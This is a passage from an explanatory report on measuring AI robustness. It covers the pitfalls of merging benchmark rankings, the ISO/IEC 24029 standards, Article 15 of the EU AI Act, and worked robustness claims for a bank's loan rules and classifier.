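- If every test places A above B, the merged ranking does too.
- The merged order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B, not on any other model.
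- The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

A common method, the win rate, ranks models by how many head-to-head comparisons they win over all the tests. It violates the condition about other models. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank models A, B and C, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

| Number of tests | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
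| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A beats B on six tests and C on four, for 10 wins. B also has 10 wins and C has 7, so A and B tie for first. D then loses to B on all nine tests but to A on only six. B now has 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper gives 17, but the rankings yield 16). B has moved ahead of A, although each test still ranks the two in the same order as before and A still beats B on six of the nine.

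Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the size of each difference in score. But averages need a rate of exchange between tests. An average of fog and blur results, for example, treats one point of accuracy in fog as worth one point under blur. Zhang and Hardt examined how much rankings depend on such rates by adding random labels to some tests. This moves every model's score on a test the same proportion of the way towards the score from guessing, which keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them, so the test counts for less in the average.

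They measured each benchmark's diversity, from 0 if all its tests rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings look random. They then searched for the irrelevant change that disturbed the merged ranking most. In seven benchmarks that use averages, diversity and sensitivity to such changes rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.77 depending on how they measured the disturbance. In eleven that use win rates, one of which ranks language models by robustness, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. In OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, an irrelevant change could move a model by 86% of the length of the table. In SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, the largest move was 33%.

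The trade-off isn't exact. GLUE had a diversity of only 0.16, yet one model could move by 72% of the table. The search could also replace 99% or more of a test's labels, which almost removes the test, so someone could reasonably argue that this change is relevant. But when at least half the labels had to stay intact, a model on OpenLLM could still move by 45% of the table.

Zhang and Hardt studied language and vision models, not symbolic systems. If their trade-off extends further, a universal robustness ranking would probably depend heavily on how the tests were weighted, because tests of fog, missing facts and reworded questions are very diverse.

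### Replies to Zhang and Hardt

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, object that a method needn't handle every possible combination of rankings, because real metrics don't produce them all. They treat metrics as voters and use majority rule, under which one model beats another if it ranks higher on more metrics. This can produce a cycle. On a test of formal logic with three metrics (accuracy, speed and brevity), GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

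Circles can't occur with an odd number of metrics if someone can arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. If the line runs from small models to large ones, for example, speed may favour the small end and accuracy a point near the large end. Gordienko and colleagues describe two other sufficient conditions and checked how often majority rule gave a coherent ranking on 57 subjects, using 83 sets of language models:

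| Three metrics used | Coherent majority rankings |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

The accuracy measures agree because they differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow around a correct answer, so merging them is safe but adds little. On OpenML, another collection, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a coherent ranking, although on 21 more a single model beat all the others. These results show that merging does not always fail, and testers can check in advance whether the ranking is coherent. But a coherent ranking can still be unsuitable. Majority rule gives each metric one vote however small the difference, so a model that is slightly faster and briefer beats one that is far more accurate.

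A different reply is that tests disagree partly because some models have been trained for them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 language models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%.

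This method measures how well a model can perform after training, which is useful to a developer who plans to adapt it. It is much less suitable for measuring robustness. Training every model on images covered with stickers would make their scores easier to compare, but the stickers would no longer be an unfamiliar condition. The method also requires trainable systems, which excludes System R and any commercial model whose provider doesn't allow training.

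*Position* (2026) argues that adding more tests of the same kind to a benchmark supplies little independent evidence, because tests within a benchmark often share data sources and design choices. Extra tests can also distort an average. If a tester has one fog test and ten almost identical blur tests, blur gets ten elevenths of the weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tests need not be weighted equally, and studies weights that prevent near-copies from gaining influence by their number.

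Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide the best evidence in favour of merging diverse tests. They define reliability as

reliability = V / (V + E)

where V is the variation in scores due to lasting differences between the things being ranked, and E is other variation that can change their order. In 22 agent benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because a model could do well in one harness and badly in another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of these model rankings by at most about 0.10.

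Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one had a much larger projected effect. It raised the reliability of a ranking of models across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75, so E fell from about 1.3 times V to a third of V. Each benchmark has peculiarities that give some models an advantage, and these advantages partly cancel out when more benchmarks are combined.

This result is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's finding that diverse benchmarks are less stable, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive change, while Hardy and colleagues estimated the typical effect of drawing different tasks, benchmarks and harnesses from the same population. A merged ranking can be steady on average even if someone who chooses the weights or the competitors can easily change it. The projection assumes that future benchmarks will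 resemble the nine, so it offers little support for pooling agent tasks with, say, tests of a theorem prover.

Even a reliable overall ranking omits information. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a large collection of agent tests, reports that scores on individual tasks contain independent dimensions that a single ranking can't represent. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that the algorithm one selects will always depend on how one combines the criteria. A partial ranking avoids some of these problems by leaving two candidates unranked when each is better on different criteria. In the missing-field test, it would leave R and C unranked as long as R withholds decisions and C doesn't. If R refused the incomplete applications instead, the partial ranking would place R above C, because R would then lose fewer correct decisions and add fewer wrong ones.

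## How standards and law turn the definition into tests

Suppliers and regulators need an agreed way to test a claim that, for example, a loan system is robust. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks gives organisations a procedure for choosing their own metrics and limits. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves the technical detail to standards.

### Six steps and three kinds of method

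The first part of the series is an overview without binding requirements. In it, ISO/IEC (2021) describe a typical assessment in six steps:

1. State the robustness goals, and the metrics that will show whether the system meets them.
2. Write a test protocol that covers the methods, the data and the unusual cases to include.
3. Run the tests in the real world, in a simulation or both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
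5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the system has met the goals, and return to an earlier step if it hasn't.

ISO/IEC cite the plans that researchers write before a clinical investigation as an example for step 2. A written plan makes it harder to report only the tests that went well. Step 6 weakens this protection, because an organisation that misses its goals may change its metrics as well as its system. An inadequate system with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. A buyer should ask how many rounds of testing preceded the one in the supplier's report.

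The goals also have to be specific. ISO/IEC reject the goal "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, because a network could meet it completely or not at all depending on the input.

ISO/IEC sort the available methods into three families:

| Methods | Basis | Question about the system | Question when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Metrics calculated on stated datasets | Does a measured property reach its target? | How much does measured performance change? |
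| Formal | Mathematical proof | Does the property hold throughout the domain of use? | Are the new conditions still inside the domain that the proof covers? |
| Empirical | Trials, observation and expert judgement | Does the system behave well in this scenario? | Does it still do so in other scenarios? |

The bank would use a statistical method if it blanked fields on test forms and counted the correct decisions. It would use an empirical one if loan officers tried System C, the learned classifier, in one branch for a month and reported what they thought of it. Another team might not reproduce the officers' verdict, so ISO/IEC usually want both kinds of evidence. They also accept that each family of methods supplies only partial indicators of robustness, which an evaluator has to combine.

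### What ISO/IEC require of a proof

The second part of the series covers formal methods. In the process ISO/IEC (2023) describes, an analyst models every possible behaviour of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and checks it with a tool such as a solver. The check can produce a proof, produce a counterexample, or be inconclusive, and a supplier can't count an inconclusive result as a pass.

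The analyst must first define the domain, the set of inputs for which the network is meant to work, by clear attributes. For a face detector, these might be a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face in view. To prove that a network copes with noise, the analyst must also state a stability property. This can be a closed question (does the output vary by less than a set amount?) or an open one (how large is the region in which the output stays the same?). ISO/IEC advise against stability properties for chaotic systems, in which a tiny change in input should produce a very different output.

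Most proofs are local. For example, one might show that the network still recognises a particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC consider global properties easier to specify for systems whose inputs each have a meaning, such as those that prevent aircraft collisions. The fields on a loan form also have meanings, so the bank could try to prove that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never turns one of C's approvals into a refusal.

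A note in the published text describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way. The 2022 draft described it as more likely to do so, which makes more sense.

### Five statistical measures and their thresholds

The third part, on statistical methods, isn't finished. ISO's catalogue listed it in June 2026 as a draft on which voting had closed, and no published edition seems to have followed. Under the December 2025 text of ISO's draft, an organisation must document whether it is assessing robustness inside the intended domain of use or outside it. The draft covers five kinds of measure:

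| Measure | What the tester calculates | Can one system pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance under expected conditions minus performance under unexpected ones | Yes |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases in which the system reacts wrongly to a known change, such as a typing error | Yes |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property | Yes |
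| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters a decision | No, it only compares models |
| Curvature | How curved the geometric shape formed by the network's outputs is | No, it only compares models |

The restriction on the last two seems wise, because a bank can work out how many wrong decisions it can tolerate, but nobody can say how much curvature makes a classifier unsafe for lending.

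For the first three, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it from the task, the context and existing good practice. The drafters want this done when a project begins. Otherwise, developers must set the threshold during development in light of the system's baseline performance. They could then choose one they already expect the system to meet.

The draft also counts a system as robust when its *measured* drop is below the threshold, which ignores sampling error. Suppose the bank allows a loss of 5 points and System R, its three hand-written rules, has a true loss of 6 when fields are blank. If the bank scores R on 1,000 ordinary applications and 1,000 different ones with blanks, R will pass about a quarter of the time. The 2021 overview is better here because it includes an appropriate statistical test among the things an evaluator needs to make a decision.

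Another weakness is the use of entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probability over different answers. The drafters treat low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. But a network can assign high probability to a wrong answer, and C might well give its highest scores to the applicants who have slanted their answers most skilfully.

The rules on data are more useful. They let a tester use minimal pairs, such as a complete loan form and the same form without an income, to isolate the effect of one change. The tester can instead use two separate sets, such as applications from a good year and from a recession, which can capture changes that nobody knows how to simulate. The tester must examine each perturbation alone where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For example, if C loses 1 point to blank fields and 3 to a recession, it may lose more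 than 4 when a recession makes worried applicants leave more fields blank.

After release, the organisation must collect data from actual use at intervals that reflect the risk, and test the system on them against the original thresholds. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must test each updated version on the old distribution as well as the new one. This should reveal, for example, whether a loan classifier that has adapted to a recession has become worse at classifying applications from ordinary years.

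### Systems without a neural network

All three parts of the series cover only neural networks, although the 2021 workflow mentions a "neural network (or other technique)" and would suit R just as well. In a non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) extends ISO/IEC's notion of stability to rule systems, decision trees and statistical learning methods, wherever users expect a consistent response to small variations.

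Stability is a suitable measure for R only if the tester allows for real changes in income. A test that counted every changed decision as a fault would penalise R for applying the bank's limit.

AESIA's main example, a program that separates false reports from true ones, has a related problem. The program's worst mistake is to dismiss a true report. To test it, the developer selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and examines how the program's output varies. Replacing even one word, such as "knife" with "spoon", can alter what a report alleges, so some changed classifications will be correct. Somebody has to read the altered reports to find out which.

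The 24029 series has no part on theorem provers, planners or rule engines, but more general standards apply to them. ISO/IEC 25059 lists robustness among the qualities of any AI system, and ISO/IEC mention that car makers already have to justify the design and testing of any embedded software under ISO 26262, which would include a rule-based controller. Neither standard provides a method for measuring how well a rule base works when facts are missing. Rule checkers such as KB-Reducer, degradation studies and proof checking can do parts of that job, but an engineer has to combine them without a robustness standard like the one for neural networks.

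### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on robustness are in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems:

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle |
| 2 | The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods |
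| 3 | The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use |
| 4 | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which backup plans may help. If it keeps learning, the provider must also deal with feedback loops that could make its outputs biased |
| 5 | The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes |

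Secondary sources don't always use these numbers. Tamponi and colleagues, for instance, cite the duty on errors and faults as paragraph 3.

Article 15 contains no metric, tolerance or minimum score. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which depends on what the system is for, and the ISO/IEC draft leaves the threshold to the organisation. A provider who follows both could therefore choose the threshold its own product has to meet. Article 13 limits this freedom a little by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

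Paragraph 5 places deliberately misleading inputs under cybersecurity, whereas the ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to them as robustness inside the intended domain. European standards bodies follow the Act's division and cover such inputs in a separate cybersecurity draft, CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*. It is also unclear whether an applicant who slants the answers on her own form counts as an outsider exploiting a vulnerability under paragraph 5. The bank needs the test however it is classified, but it might have to report C's result on slanted answers under cybersecurity in one document and under robustness in another.

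An amending law of 2026, the Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems that are regulated products or their safety components, as in medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The earlier date applies to C because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a provider who breaches its obligations may be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

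These duties may not apply to R, since three fixed threshold checks probably aren't an AI system under the Act. But the bank can't use R to exempt C. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status. If C scores each application and one of R's rules then blocks past defaulters, it would be prudent to test the whole service as well as C.

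### A European standard still in preparation

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request and that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who does so meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which the Commission announced in October 2026. It covers quality management, so a provider can't use it to show that a system is robust.

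StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request. The responsible committee first planned to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2, which AESIA's guide describes as the future foundation for assessing them. The committee has since reorganised the work, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Robustness has a new Part 5, which DIN, Germany's standards body, lists in its catalogue under *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project that began on 4 August 2026. Accuracy has a new Part 4. DIN's entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary mentions only transparency, so anyone who orders the draft by its title may get the wrong subject.

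The duties for systems like C will begin 16 months after the start of work on Part 5. According to DIN, the Part 2 project started in September 2025 and will produce a draft in January 2027, which is also about 16 months. At that pace, Part 5 would only be a draft when the duties begin. Its writers may move faster if they can reuse existing text, but the bank should still prepare to justify C's robustness without a harmonised standard.

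### General or sector-specific standards?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone are not enough, because the relevant perturbations depend on the use case, the data and the model. They propose general standards to set shared principles and terms, and standards for each domain to list its typical perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and their own experience. Tamponi and colleagues expect the repository to change faster than standards can, which matters because a benchmark may be obsolete within months.

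The Commission's research centre, the JRC, prefers a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that general rules take less work to write and maintain. They also help companies whose products cross sectors. A firm that sells one language model to banks, clinics and schools would otherwise have to reconcile three standards that might define the same term differently. More sector-specific standards would also add to the workload of the committee, which already has 35 standards under development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

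Sectors may also be the wrong way to divide up standards. Tamponi and colleagues' kidney cancer and tuberculosis models are both used in health care, so a health care standard would cover both and still leave developers to choose between testing against attacks and testing on new patients.

But if a general standard only tells providers to choose suitable tests, they may choose easy ones. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the JRC also wants general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, and they doubt that a standard can be both general and prescriptive enough. In its formal request, the Commission is more flexible. It calls for general standards, allows specifications for particular domains, and expects at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. The original plan for prEN 18229-2 was similar. According to DIN's 2025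 summary, it would combine general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. StandICT.eu's catalogue summary of the new accuracy part no longer mentions such a method.

Standards may work best if a general one specifies what every robustness claim must contain and narrower documents set the numbers where similar systems can do similar harm. Regulators could then require any provider to state a tolerance, while specialists in tumour detection decide how large a drop in recall a hospital can accept. A repository would help with choosing tests, but Tamponi and colleagues intend providers' contributions to be informative only, so following them would not bring the legal advantage of a harmonised standard. The repository's editors would also need to check who benefits from a proposed test, since suppliers have a reason to recommend tests their products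 pass.

### What an audit has to cover

An auditor has to judge whether test results are good enough to support the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived from them 43 requirements for any framework for such audits. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were agreement or strong agreement, and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and services that outside suppliers control.

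Such broad approval shows that practitioners find little on the list irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because it is easy to agree that an audit should cover one more thing. A company with two weeks and one auditor can't treat 43 requirements as equally important. The practitioners never rated the 44th requirement, and nobody has yet evaluated how well the list works in real audits. A good trial would give two teams of auditors the same systems with known weaknesses, let only one team use the list, and compare what they find.

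An auditor's access also limits what they can verify. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only query the system, those who can inspect its parameters, and those who can also see code, data, documents and internal test results. An auditor who could only send forms to C could confirm its accuracy on new applications but couldn't find out whether the bank had tried ten thresholds before reporting one.

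### Two model claims

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, according to stated criteria. The bank could write claims for R and C as follows, again with invented figures:

| | System R (rules) | System C (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | The three rules, with a blank field treated as a failed check | One fixed version of the model, with an approval threshold of 0.8 |
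| **Performance measure** | Share of decisions that match the panel of loan officers | The same |
| **Baseline** | 90% on 1,000 ordinary applications | 93% on 2,000 ordinary applications |
| **Condition set** | Each field is blank with a probability of up to 3%, independently of the others | The same blanks, or a recession like the last one, but not both together |
| **Tolerance and floor** | A loss of at most 5 points, and an accuracy of at least 85% | The same |
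| **Result** | 87.4% at the highest rate of blanks | 92% with blanks, 90% in the recession |
| **Evidence** | An exhaustive check of the rules, and a calculation from the 1,000 applications | The same 2,000 forms with fields deleted, and 2,000 applications from the last recession |
| **Not covered** | Recessions, slanted answers, fields that tend to be blank together | Slanted answers, on which C scored 83%, and deeper recessions |

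Each of R's three checks can be passed, failed or blank, which makes 27 combinations. A program can run all of them and confirm that, for every possible applicant, deleting a field never turns a refusal into an approval. The accuracy figure is less certain. At a blank rate of 3%, R still grants about 91% of its approvals (0.97³), which leaves 292 correct approvals and 582 correct refusals per 1,000 applications, an accuracy of 87.4%. The sampling error is about 1.8 points either way, so R's accuracy should still be above 85%.

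The claim about R leaves out recessions and slanted answers because each earlier sample had only 1,000 applications, too few to rule out true losses above the tolerance. The bank could add these conditions after testing R on more applications.

No exhaustive check is available for C, so the claim about it rests on samples. C's loss in the recession is 3 points, with a sampling error of about 1.7 either way, which is just precise enough. If the bank had used 1,000 applications per sample, the true loss could have been as high as 5.4 points. The figure also comes from a single recession, and a larger sample from it wouldn't show how C would perform in a different kind of recession.

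Both claims no longer apply if the bank changes the rules, the model, the threshold or the form. C's claim also doesn't cover the one condition applicants can create themselves. Before relying on C, the bank would have to verify the fields applicants can slant, or retrain C without them and test it again.
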